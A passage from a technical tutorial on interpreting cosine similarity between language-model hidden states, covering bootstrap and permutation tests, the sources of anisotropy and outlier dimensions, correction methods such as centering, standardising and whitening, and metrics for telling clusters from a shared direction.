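Bootstrapping draws vectors with replacement, so it selects some more than once. Two copies of the same vector have a cosine of 1, and a new study would not produce such pairs. On average, they make up 1/n of the pairs in a bootstrap sample of n vectors, which raises the mean m by about (1 − m)/n. With 20 generations and a true mean of 0.3, the bootstrap values would center on 0.335.

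One remedy is to drop these pairs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) do this in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* when they resample the stimuli in studies that compare brain activity with computational models, and they confirm in simulations that it estimates the variability well. The other remedy, the vertex bootstrap, replaces each of these pairs with one drawn at random from the original data.

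The shortcut can handle the first remedy. If a bootstrap sample contains vector i a total of cᵢ times, then

m* = (|Σ cᵢuᵢ|² − Σ cᵢ²) / (n² − Σ cᵢ²)

Suppose a sample from the earlier example contains the vector at 0 degrees twice and the vector at 90 degrees once. The weighted sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5, and Σ cᵢ² is also 5, so m* is 0. This is correct because the only two different vectors in the sample are perpendicular. Keeping the duplicate pair would give 0.33.

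When each generation contributes several vectors, a similar formula gives the similarity between generations. Let s be the sum of the unit vectors in a generation, k their number, and c the number of times the sample contains that generation. Then

m* = (|Σ cs|² − Σ c²|s|²) / ((Σ ck)² − Σ c²k²)

with each sum running over the generations. This leaves out all pairs from the same generation, including pairs between two copies of it. With every c set to 1, it gives the similarity between generations in the original data.

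#### How far to trust the interval

The vertex bootstrap was in use before its theory was developed. *Snowboot* (2019), a paper on network analysis software, describes the method as popular in the social sciences but reports no known theoretical guarantees for it. *Bootstrapping Networks with Latent Space Structure* (Levin and Levina, 2019) proved that a related bootstrap works for averages over pairs under a particular network model. Fogliato and colleagues then showed that the vertex bootstrap gives the correct mean and variance of error rates in large samples.

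These results are for large samples. Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow in small samples, so an interval from ten generations is only a rough guide. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same ten generations.

### Comparing two conditions

Suppose a model produces 20 answers under one instruction and 20 under another, and the first set has a higher mean cosine. A permutation test estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the instruction had no effect on the hidden states. It shuffles the 40 condition labels among the answers, recomputes the difference in means, and repeats this many times.

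A permutation test has to shuffle the labels of whole generations, so that all the vectors from one generation stay together. Shuffling the labels of pairs would treat the pairs as separate observations. It would also put the same generation in one condition for some of its pairs and in the other condition for the rest, which can't happen in real data. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, a study of visual perception, follows the same principle in a different test. The researchers shuffled the identities of individual images 1,000 times and recomputed their whole analysis of pairwise dissimilarities each time.

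The number of generations limits how small the p-value can be. Three generations per condition allow only 20 ways of assigning the labels. Swapping the two conditions doesn't change the size of the difference, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. With five per condition there are 252 assignments, and the limit is about 0.008.

If both conditions use the same prompts, the test should swap the two condition labels within each prompt, which keeps differences between prompts from obscuring the effect. When a prompt has several generations under each condition, their labels should all be swapped together. *Workflow Topology–Guided Skill Loading for Agentic AI in Clinical Trial Data Pipelines* uses a simpler version for an outcome measured separately for each task. The researchers averaged repeated runs of each task, took the differences between conditions, and tested them by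 flipping their signs.

A small p-value doesn't identify the cause of the difference. If one instruction leads to longer answers, and the vectors are averages over tokens, the test may well be detecting the effect of length.

### The procedure

1. Decide whether the independent unit is the prompt or the generation, and fix the layer, token positions and other choices before looking at the results.
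2. Convert the hidden states to 32-bit numbers and divide each by its length. If each text is represented by an average over tokens, take the average first and then divide it by its length.
3. Add up the unit vectors, using 64-bit numbers for the sum, and compute m from |S|² and n. If a unit contributes several vectors, use the formula for similarity between generations. Check the code on the three-vector example.
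4. Compute the same value for unrelated texts with the same layer, positions and template.
5. Draw 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole units, leave out comparisons of a unit with itself, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting means as an approximate 95% interval.
6. To compare two conditions, compute the difference between their means and a bootstrap interval for it, resampling each condition separately or, if they share prompts, resampling the prompts.
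7. Shuffle the condition labels of whole units 10,000 times, or swap them within prompts in a paired design. If b of the shuffled differences are at least as large in size as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/10,001.
8. Report the means, the intervals, the p-value, and the number of independent units as well as the number of vectors.

### Exact computation or random pairs

Many published values come from a random sample of pairs. Sampling adds an error of about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the pairwise similarities and n is the number of sampled pairs. If σ is 0.1, this error is about 0.003 for 1,000 pairs and 0.001 for 10,000, which is small enough for most purposes.

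The sampling error covers only the choice of pairs, not the choice of texts. Timkey and van Schijndel drew their 500,000 pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens, so each token appeared in about twelve pairs on average. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 1, and the sampling error of their means is at most about 0.0014. But the tokens came from only about 660 sequences of 128 tokens each, and some of these sequences may come from the same article. A different selection of articles could change the result by more than 0.0014, and drawing more pairs from the same tokens wouldn't reveal it.

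Computing the exact mean would also have taken less computation, with 85,000 vector additions instead of 500,000 dot products. Measurements of anisotropy often exclude pairs from the same text. The formula for similarity between generations can do this, with texts in place of generations.

Sampling random pairs is still useful for seeing how the cosines are distributed, because the sum vector gives only their mean. A histogram of several thousand sampled cosines can show whether a mean of 0.5 comes from values near 0.5 or from a mixture of very high and very low ones.

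## Why unrelated hidden states look alike, and how to correct for it

Hidden states of unrelated text point in similar directions because they share a large component. Researchers can subtract this component before computing cosines, but the result depends on how they estimate it, and one tempting method gives nearly the same result for any data.

### A mean plus a deviation

Let μ be the average hidden state over a reference corpus, which is a broad sample of unrelated text. The direction of μ is the shared direction. Every hidden state is then μ plus a deviation of its own. For two hidden states with deviations a and b, the dot product is

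(μ + a) · (μ + b) = |μ|² + μ · a + μ · b + a · b

Over many unrelated pairs, the last three terms average to zero, which leaves |μ|². The squared length of a hidden state averages |μ|² + s², where s is the typical (root-mean-square) length of a deviation. Dividing the first average by the second gives

mean cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + s²)

This is exact if all the hidden states have the same length. The mean cosine is 0.5 when the deviations are as long as the mean, and 0.8 when they are half as long.

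Adler and colleagues report the lengths needed to test the formula. For each of the 1,000 most frequent entries in a model's vocabulary, they averaged the hidden states of its occurrences in a sample of web text. Then they measured the length of the overall average and the mean distance of the 1,000 averages from it. The last column below shows the formula's result for their figures.

| Model and layer | Length of the mean | Typical deviation | Implied mean cosine |
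|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 67 | 54 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166 | 79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379 | 115 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B, embeddings | 26 | 78 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 96 | 65 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 26 | 424 | 281 | 0.70 |

For GPT-2's last layer, the implied similarity of 0.92 is close to the 0.885 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured directly. At layers 8 and 11 they measured 0.46 and 0.64, well below the implied values, probably because averaging all occurrences of a token removes the differences between its contexts and makes s too small. In one estimate that weights all coordinates equally, Adler and colleagues found that token identity explains only about a quarter of the variance at layer 11. Multiplying s² by four to correct for this lowers the implied similarity at that layer from 0.82 to 0.53, and the measured 0.64 lies between the two.

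The table also shows why similarity rises so steeply at the end of GPT-2. From layer 8 to layer 12, the typical deviation doubles, so the tokens' hidden states move further apart, but the cosine still rises because the mean grows almost sixfold. A final-layer similarity near 0.9 is therefore no evidence that the model has lost the distinctions between tokens.

### Where the shared component comes from

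#### Rare tokens

Gao and colleagues traced anisotropy to tokens that rarely or never occur in the training text (*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, 2019). According to Godey and colleagues' summary of the argument, these tokens push all representations away from the origin in one direction.

The formula for next-token probabilities shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has the final hidden state h at some position and gives each token a probability p. A step of gradient descent then changes each token's row in the output matrix in proportion to

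- (1 − p)h for the token that actually came next;
- −ph for every other token.

Each training step moves the correct token's row of the output matrix towards the hidden state h and all the other rows away from it. The row of a token that never occurs only moves away, so over millions of positions it drifts in the direction opposite to the average hidden state. The rows of other rare tokens drift the same way. The model can then make all of these tokens less likely at once by giving every hidden state a component that points away from their rows, which makes the hidden states more alike. If the output matrix and the embedding table share weights, the drift also affects the input embeddings.

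Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) extended this account in *Too Much in Common*. Godey and colleagues report that Biś et al. found that subtracting the vectors' average made them almost perfectly isotropic. This confirms that the vectors share a common shift, but not that rare tokens caused it.

Godey and colleagues tested whether rare tokens explain anisotropy by examining models that build their representations from characters or bytes, which rare tokens should affect much less. All four architectures were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Some bytes are much rarer than others, so frequency could still play a part. But Godey and colleagues also found anisotropy in speech and image transformers, where word frequency is an unlikely cause.

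#### The Adam optimiser

The account based on rare tokens is incomplete, because plain gradient descent can push the rows of the output embedding matrix apart but can't move their average. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one comes next. Their rows change in proportion to 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, where h is the hidden state. These changes sum to zero, as they do for any vocabulary, because the probabilities sum to one.

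Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradients. On the first step, this makes every change the same size. In the example, one row moves towards h and two move equally far away from it, so the average row moves away too. With 50,000 tokens, one row moves towards h and 49,999 move away. Later in training, the changes still don't cancel, because rare tokens have small gradients, and dividing by these enlarges their steps relative to those of frequent tokens.

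Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) attribute anisotropy to Adam and propose a variant, Coupled Adam, that suppresses it. Holmström and colleagues suggest using Coupled Adam in future experiments on how anisotropy affects multilingual models. Training models that differ only in optimiser, Adam or Coupled Adam, would also test whether Adam causes anisotropy.

Both accounts start from the output matrix, and it is less clear why they would produce a shared direction in the middle of the network. They also need to explain why anisotropy differs so much between models. Shravan compared the embedding tables of six current models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

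#### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues looked for a cause inside the transformer block. They fed 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings to an untrained block with BERT's initial weights. They added the same vector to every embedding and gradually made that vector longer. The outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. As the added vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning that each position put more of its weight on a few others.

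Godey and colleagues then examined checkpoints from the training of a BERT model. An attention head sets its weights by taking the dot product of a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read. Over training, the average query and the average key came to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. The dot products grew and attention became sharper in every layer. They conclude that training favours sharp attention and that this may produce the shared component.

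Larger dot products don't sharpen attention by themselves. If a common component adds the same amount to a query's score with every key, the softmax cancels it. The shared part of the queries affects attention only if it adds more to some keys' scores than to others', in which case all positions tend to attend to the same keys.

Machina and Mercer (2024) deny that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, and some results from Godey and colleagues support them. Two of Godey and colleagues' vision transformers, MiT and ViT, had low average similarity in every layer although both use self-attention. Most convolutional networks, which don't use it, were close to isotropic, but ResNet-50 was not. Holmström and colleagues found mean cosines above 0.85 in the middle of nearly every model they tested, but the mean for XGLM-4.5B drops to 0.57 partway through, while those for the other XGLM models don't.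 Attention probably encourages a shared component but doesn't make one inevitable, and training details seem to matter too.

### Outlier dimensions

In some models, most of the shared component lies in a handful of coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel, who call them "rogue dimensions", found them by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Averaging each coordinate's term over random pairs gives its contribution to the mean cosine. The table shows the three largest contributions as shares of that mean. XLNet is a transformer language model from 2019.

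| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If the shared direction is computed from hidden states scaled to length one, these shares are also its squared coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, its largest coordinate is therefore √0.763, or 0.87, so the direction is about 29 degrees from a single axis. In layer 11 of XLNet, the angle is less than 4 degrees.

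Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space. Their decomposition shows where the shared component lies, but not how similar the hidden states would be without it. For example, two copies of the vector (10, 1) have a cosine of 1, and the first coordinate contributes 99% of it. If we delete that coordinate, the cosine is still 1. To find the remaining similarity, we have to recompute the cosine without the outlier coordinates.

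#### The average and the differences between pairs

An outlier dimension with nearly the same value in every hidden state raises all the cosines together and has little effect on which pairs are most alike, but one that varies a lot can determine how the pairs rank. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines without the dimensions that contributed most to them, then measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

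| Model and layer | Without the largest coordinate | Without the three largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, embeddings | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate contributes 76% of the mean cosine similarity but has a modest effect on the ranking of pairs. Without it, the other coordinates still explain 82% of the variance in similarity across pairs. The next two coordinates contribute only 21% of the mean, but removing them as well cuts the explained variance to 23%. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate determines almost all of the variation.

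The published values for removing five coordinates match those for removing three, to three decimal places, in every transformer layer listed. This looks like a copying error, so the values for five are best ignored.

#### Do the models use them?

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine made almost no difference. In BERT, the gap between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller. Removing an outlier dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary coordinate did, but not nearly in proportion to its effect on the cosine.

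The outliers' values depended strongly on whether the token was a full stop and whether it came first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between tokens in first position was above 0.99, regardless of which tokens they were. Two texts could therefore differ in raw similarity because of their punctuation.

#### Massive activations in newer models

Outlier dimensions are not limited to older models. Adler and colleagues looked for coordinates whose typical size, at some layer, was more than 15 times that of the median coordinate. They found the following numbers:

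| Model | Coordinates | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 53 |

A coordinate 15 times as large as the median contributes 225 times as much to the hidden state's squared length. If all ten outliers in GPT-2 reached this threshold in the same layer and the other coordinates had the median size, the outliers would make up about three quarters of the squared length.

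Sun and colleagues (2024) called such values "massive activations". According to Adler and colleagues' summary of that work, the values are roughly the same whatever the input, so they act more like a fixed bias than a record of the text. Other research links them to what happens when an attention head has no useful information to add. The head's attention weights must still sum to one, so the weight often goes to the first token. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) argue that this behaviour produces the outliers. Adler and colleagues found that the first position receives about 40% of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, 49% in Qwen3-14B and 65% in two Llama models.

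Adler and colleagues measured the effect of these outlier dimensions using a simplified version of each model that predicts the average hidden state of every token. When they held the outlier dimensions at their average values, the last-layer cosine between predicted and true averages rose from 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma-2, and from 0.72 to 0.82 in Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly in the two Llama models. In the first three models, the outliers seem to have added more error than information about the tokens.

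### Subtracting a reference mean

The most direct correction is to subtract μ from each hidden state before computing cosines. Ethayarajh's adjustment instead subtracts a baseline from the computed cosine, so it can't change which pairs are most alike.

Subtracting the common vector (5, 5) from the earlier pair (6, 5) and (5, 6) lowers their cosine from 0.98 to 0. But if we estimate the common vector as (4, 4), subtracting it gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which still have a cosine of 0.8, so most of the false similarity remains.

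If the estimated mean is off by a vector of length e, unrelated hidden states will still have a mean cosine of about e²/(e² + s²) after it is subtracted. With the lengths given above for GPT-2's last layer, an error of 10% in the mean leaves a similarity of about 0.1. Sampling error alone is rarely this large, because with N independent reference texts it adds a similarity of only about 1/N.

A mismatch between the reference corpus and the texts under study is a greater danger. The reference hidden states need to come from the same layer, token positions and template as the ones being studied, and the style of the text may matter too. Adler and colleagues used attention patterns to predict GPT-2's average hidden states for web text. Their accuracy fell from 0.910 to 0.826 when the attention patterns came from books published before 1919 instead of web text. They centered the averages before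 scoring them, so the result doesn't isolate a change in the mean, but it shows that a model's average hidden states depend on the corpus.

The mean also has to be estimated again after fine-tuning. Holmström and colleagues needed 20 directions to account for 98% of the variance in the base version of BLOOM-560M but only two in the instruction-tuned version, though the two measurements came from neighbouring layers.

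The correction affects some measures more than others. Holmström and colleagues also computed a score from 0 to 1 based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Subtracting the mean vector changed this score by at most 0.010 for single tokens and by up to 0.127 for averages over whole sentences, as one would expect if averaging strengthens the common component. It usually changes mean pairwise cosine similarity much more, because that measure depends on the values of all the cosines and not only on which vectors are closest.

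#### The trap of centering a sample on itself

Without a reference corpus, it is tempting to subtract the average of the same vectors whose similarity one wants to measure. Consider two sets of three vectors:

- (10, 1, 0), (10, −0.5, 0.87) and (10, −0.5, −0.87), with a mean cosine of about 0.985;
- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a mean cosine of 0.

Centering each set on its own average gives both a mean cosine of −0.5, because any centered set of n equally long vectors has a mean cosine of −1/(n − 1). Unequal lengths change this value somewhat, but it still doesn't measure how similar the vectors were before centering.

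The individual cosines in a centered set can still be informative. Adler and colleagues subtract the mean of 1,000 token averages from each one, and they compare predicted vectors with true ones, or one pattern of cosines with another. They don't use the average cosine over all pairs.

Subtracting the combined average of two conditions can make them seem to point in opposite directions, because it moves the origin to a point between them. If the two groups are equally large, their means end up at the same distance d on opposite sides of zero. Pairs from the same group then have a mean cosine of about d²/(d² + s²), where s is the root-mean-square distance of a hidden state from its group mean, and pairs from different groups have the negative of that. If d is half of s, these values are 0.2 and −0.2, even if every raw cosine was above 0.9.

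### Standardising and ranking

Subtracting the reference mean removes the effect of an outlier dimension that is constant, but not of one that varies. Standardising corrects for both, because it also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the reference corpus, which gives all coordinates equal weight.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by an average over 200 to 500 contexts and checked whether the cosines ranked the pairs as people did. Standardising was the most reliable correction, improving the match with human ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. With raw cosines, the last layers seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising, the later layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better.

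Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary greatly.

Standardising can also remove information. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance among hidden states lies between different tokens rather than between occurrences of the same token. Giving all coordinates equal weight raised this share from 40% to 90% at GPT-2's input, so the outliers had been obscuring differences between tokens. At layer 4 of Gemma-2, equal weighting lowered the share from 52% to 32%, because the coordinates with the largest variance were the ones that distinguished tokens best.

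Another option is to replace each hidden state's coordinates with their ranks and correlate the ranks. This needs no reference corpus, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it improved agreement in every layer of all four transformers, though often by less than standardising. Ranking limits the influence of extreme values but doesn't remove the shared component, so unrelated hidden states will still have similar rankings if some coordinates are usually high and others usually low.

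### Removing directions and whitening

Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the directions with the most variance. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven. This generally helped, but agreement with human similarity judgments remained poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but no number of removed directions gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer.

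The top directions hold different information in different models. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's language from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. The classifiers failed when given only the two directions that hold 98% of the variance, but were right 96% to 99% of the time when given all the others. Removing the top two would therefore make differences between languages much more visible in the cosine. In XGLM and OPT, it took hundreds or thousands of directions to hold 98% of the variance, and those directions carried most of the information about a text's language.

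Holmström and colleagues don't identify the two directions in Qwen3. Very long hidden states at the first token could produce them. If 3 in every 100 hidden states have length 100 along one direction and the rest have length 1, the long ones account for over 99% of the variance. Before removing any directions, a researcher should check whether dropping the first token has the same effect.

Whitening rotates the coordinate axes to the directions of greatest variance, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated over the reference corpus. It then standardises each new coordinate by dividing it by its standard deviation. This gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, whitening would reduce two directions' share of the variance from 98% to 0.05% and raise the share of the other 4,094 from 2% to 99.95%.

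Whitening also needs a reference corpus with more hidden states than coordinates, preferably many times more. Otherwise the estimated variance in some directions is zero. Whitening a small sample using its own mean and covariance is worse than centering it on its own mean. With 100 hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, every pair generally ends up with a cosine of exactly −1/99, so even the pattern of similarities is lost.

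A reasonable choice for most purposes is to report both the raw mean cosine and the value after subtracting a matched reference mean, then repeat the calculation with standardised coordinates. If the comparison reverses between these versions, a few coordinates probably drive the result, and the per-coordinate decomposition can identify them.

### Objections to correcting

Anisotropy may not be a defect. Holmström and colleagues trained models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, with mean cosines of 0.99, had transfer scores of 0.67 and 0.65, among the best. BLOOM-560M, with a mean cosine of 0.86, scored only 0.44. But OPT-6.7B also has a mean cosine of 0.99 and scored 0.41, probably because its original training data was mostly English. High similarity clearly doesn't prevent good transfer, but these results don't suggest that it causes good transfer.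 Holmström and colleagues also cite Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), who found that making hidden states less isotropic during fine-tuning could improve performance.

This is an argument against treating anisotropy as a fault in the model, but it doesn't make raw cosines easier to interpret. Holmström and colleagues cite other studies which found that making multilingual hidden states more isotropic after training improved comparisons of meaning across languages.

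Removing outlier dimensions may also discard information that a researcher wants, such as some of the signal about position or punctuation. The results for Gemma-2 show that it can remove some information about token identity too, so a correction that works for one model may be wrong for another.

Steck and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic problem that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply one of the learned factors in the final normalisation by ten and divide the corresponding weights in the output matrix by ten, every prediction stays the same. But rescaling one coordinate by ten can move a cosine between 0 and 0.98, as the earlier example of the final normalisation showed.

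This applies most directly to hidden states read after the final normalisation, in models with a separate output matrix. If the model shares that matrix with the embedding table, changing it also changes the input. Standardising each coordinate removes the dependence on scale, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor applied to the coordinate. Subtracting the mean alone isn't enough, since the deviations still depend on the scale.

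## Telling clusters from a shared direction

A high mean pairwise cosine similarity can come from clusters, a shared direction, or both, and you can't tell which from the mean alone. Subtracting a reference mean from the hidden states removes the shared direction, but the recomputed similarity is still a single average, so clusters may not show up in it.

### Sets with the same mean

Consider three sets of 100 unit vectors, each with 4,950 pairs:

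- Right-angled groups: 50 vectors point along one axis and 50 along another. The 2,450 pairs within a group have a cosine of 1 and the 2,500 pairs between groups have a cosine of 0, so the mean is 0.495.
- Cone: every pair has a cosine of 0.495. The vectors surround a shared direction, and none is closer to one neighbour than to another.
- Opposite groups: 50 vectors point one way and 50 the reverse. The mean is (2,450 − 2,500)/4,950, or −0.01.

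The right-angled groups and the cone have the same mean cosine similarity, but only the groups are clusters. The opposite groups are as clustered as vectors can be, yet their mean similarity is close to 0, the value expected for random directions. Opposite groups of 55 and 45 vectors would have a mean similarity of exactly 0.

A fan of 100 vectors spaced evenly along an arc of 158 degrees also has a mean of 0.495. Neighbours are 1.6 degrees apart, so the fan has no gaps. The table compares these sets with 100 random directions in 768 dimensions. The last column gives the silhouette score, explained below, for the best split into two groups.

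| Set | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Effective rank | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled groups | 0.495 | 0.495 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Cone | 0.495 | 0.245 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Opposite groups | −0.010 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fan | 0.495 | 0.503 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| Random directions | about 0 | 0.001 | about 94 | about 0 |

#### The distribution of cosines

The simplest check is a histogram of the pairwise cosines. The right-angled groups give spikes at 0 and 1, and the opposite groups give spikes at −1 and 1. The cone gives one spike at 0.495, and the fan gives a continuous spread from −0.93 to 1.

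A histogram works well for a few large groups but poorly for many small ones. With 20 groups of five vectors, only 200 of the 4,950 pairs (4%) lie within a group and form the peak near 1. A few near-duplicate texts in the sample could produce a similar peak.

The mean squared cosine summarises the same distribution in one number. Subtracting the squared mean cosine gives the variance of the cosines, which is 0.25 for the right-angled groups and 0 for the cone. The mean squared cosine also helps detect the opposite groups, because squaring stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling. But it is near 1 for a single tight bundle too, and almost the same for the fan as for the right-angled groups.

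#### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a set uses. To compute it, divide the full table of cosines, including the ones on its diagonal, by n. The eigenvalues λ of this table sum to 1, and each is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

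The right-angled groups have two eigenvalues of 0.5, so their entropy is ln 2 and their effective rank is 2. The cone has one eigenvalue of 0.5 for its shared direction, and 99 others split the remaining 0.5 equally, so its effective rank is 19.9.

An effective rank of 2 can come from two clusters, but the fan has the same value because it lies in a plane. Clusters can also have a high effective rank. If the vectors within each of the two perpendicular groups have a cosine of 0.5 with one another instead of 1, the groups are still distinct, but their effective rank is 27, higher than the cone's.

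Effective rank also depends on sample size and centering. A cone of 1,000 vectors with the same pairwise cosine has an effective rank of about 65 instead of 20. Centering each set on its own mean changes the effective rank from 2 to 1 for the right-angled groups and from 19.9 to 99 for the original cone. A study that reports effective rank therefore needs to give the number of vectors and state whether it centered them.

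The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, is the exponential of the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues. With cosine similarity, the score equals the effective rank defined here, so reporting both adds no information.

#### Similarity within and between groups

When the vectors have labels, such as the topic of each text, researchers can compare the mean cosine within groups with the mean cosine between groups. For the right-angled groups, the mean is 1 within groups and 0 between them. For the cone, both means are 0.495 however the vectors are labelled.

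A shared direction shrinks the difference between within-group and between-group similarity. If we add the same perpendicular vector of length 3 to every member of the right-angled groups, the between-group similarity rises from 0 to 0.9 and the overall mean rises to 0.95. The groups are as far apart as before, but the difference in similarity shrinks from 1 to 0.1. This is one reason to subtract a reference mean before comparing groups across layers or models.

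The labels must also come from outside the hidden states. If a clustering algorithm assigns them, similarity within groups will be high because the algorithm puts similar states together. For example, cutting the fan in half gives a similarity of 0.85 within the halves and 0.15 between them.

#### Silhouette score

The silhouette score compares each vector's own group with the nearest other group. Let a be the vector's average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of whichever other group is closest on average. Its silhouette is

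s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the set is the average of the scores of all its vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1, with high values for compact, well-separated groups. With one minus the cosine as the distance, the right-angled groups have a = 0 and b = 1, so they score 1. In the looser version, with a within-group cosine of 0.5, a rises to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.5. All pairs of vectors in the cone are the same distance apart, so any split into groups scores 0.

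The fan has a silhouette score of 0.76 when cut in half, although it has no gap, because most of its vectors are much closer to their own half than to the other. Only those near the cut score poorly. A high silhouette score is therefore not enough to show that clusters exist.

The choice of distance also affects the silhouette score. Adding a common vector to every hidden state leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged, so the shared direction does not affect a score based on Euclidean distance. However, that score depends on vector length, and outlier dimensions can dominate it.

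The time needed to compute silhouettes grows with the square of the number of vectors. *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2023) describes two faster scores that use the groups' centres. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread within groups with the distances between their centres, and lower is better. The Calinski–Harabasz measure compares the spread of the centres with the spread within groups, and higher is better. Like the silhouette, both can give good scores to a long cloud with no real clusters, because cutting it into pieces gives fairly compact groups with separate centres.

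### IsoScore and intrinsic dimension

IsoScore measures how evenly a set's variance spreads over all available directions. It centers the vectors, finds the variance along each principal direction, and measures how far these variances are from being equal. If the variance is spread evenly over k of d directions, the formula that Meyer and Buys use reduces to

IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1)

IsoScore is 0 for both the right-angled groups and the opposite groups, because each set lies on a single line after centering. With 768 coordinates, the cone scores 98/767, or 0.13, the highest possible score for 100 vectors. The fan scores almost 0, like the groups, so IsoScore can't detect clusters either.

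IsoScore measures something different from the mean cosine, as Meyer and Buys found when they continued training nine models on African languages. Adding a penalty on cosine similarity lowered the mean cosine in Qwen3-8B's final layer by 0.69 but left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. In Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty lowered the mean cosine by 0.20 and IsoScore by 0.003. The penalty removed much of the hidden states' shared direction without spreading their variance more evenly.

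Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A curved line in a 4,096-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances T₁ and T₂ from a point to its two nearest neighbours. In the simplest version, the estimate at that point is 1/ln(T₂/T₁). Distances between groups usually don't enter the formula, so the estimate is little help in detecting clusters. For the cone, T₁ and T₂ are equal, so the estimate is infinite.

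*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* raises a more serious problem, which is that the estimates don't track the true intrinsic dimension. Each layer of a typical network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can't increase intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of both language and image models. For a language model the true value is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of hidden states. The estimates did closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues across layers, which suggests that effective rank is a more direct measure of what these estimates capture.

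### Testing for clusters without labels

Clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any. To find out whether the groups are real, a researcher must compare the algorithm's score with the score it would get on similar data without clusters. That baseline score depends on which properties of the original data the comparison data share.

Random directions are again the wrong baseline. The cone has no clusters, but its mean squared cosine is almost 200 times that of random directions, so a test against them would only detect the shared direction. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the vectors gives a better baseline because it keeps the mean. However, it also destroys correlations between coordinates, so a single elongated cloud would look clustered compared with its rounder shuffled versions.

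The null data should therefore have the same mean and covariance as the hidden states but no groups. A normal distribution meets both conditions, and the test can go as follows:

1. Remove exact duplicates and first tokens, and take one vector per text, so that a text's own tokens can't form a cluster.
2. Cluster the vectors into two groups, then three, and so on up to a fixed limit, and keep the best silhouette score.
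3. Generate a null set of the same size. For each new vector, draw a random weight from a standard normal distribution for every observed vector. Multiply the observed vectors' deviations from the mean by these weights, add them up, divide by √(n − 1), and add the mean back.
4. Repeat step 2 on the null set, including the choice of the number of groups.
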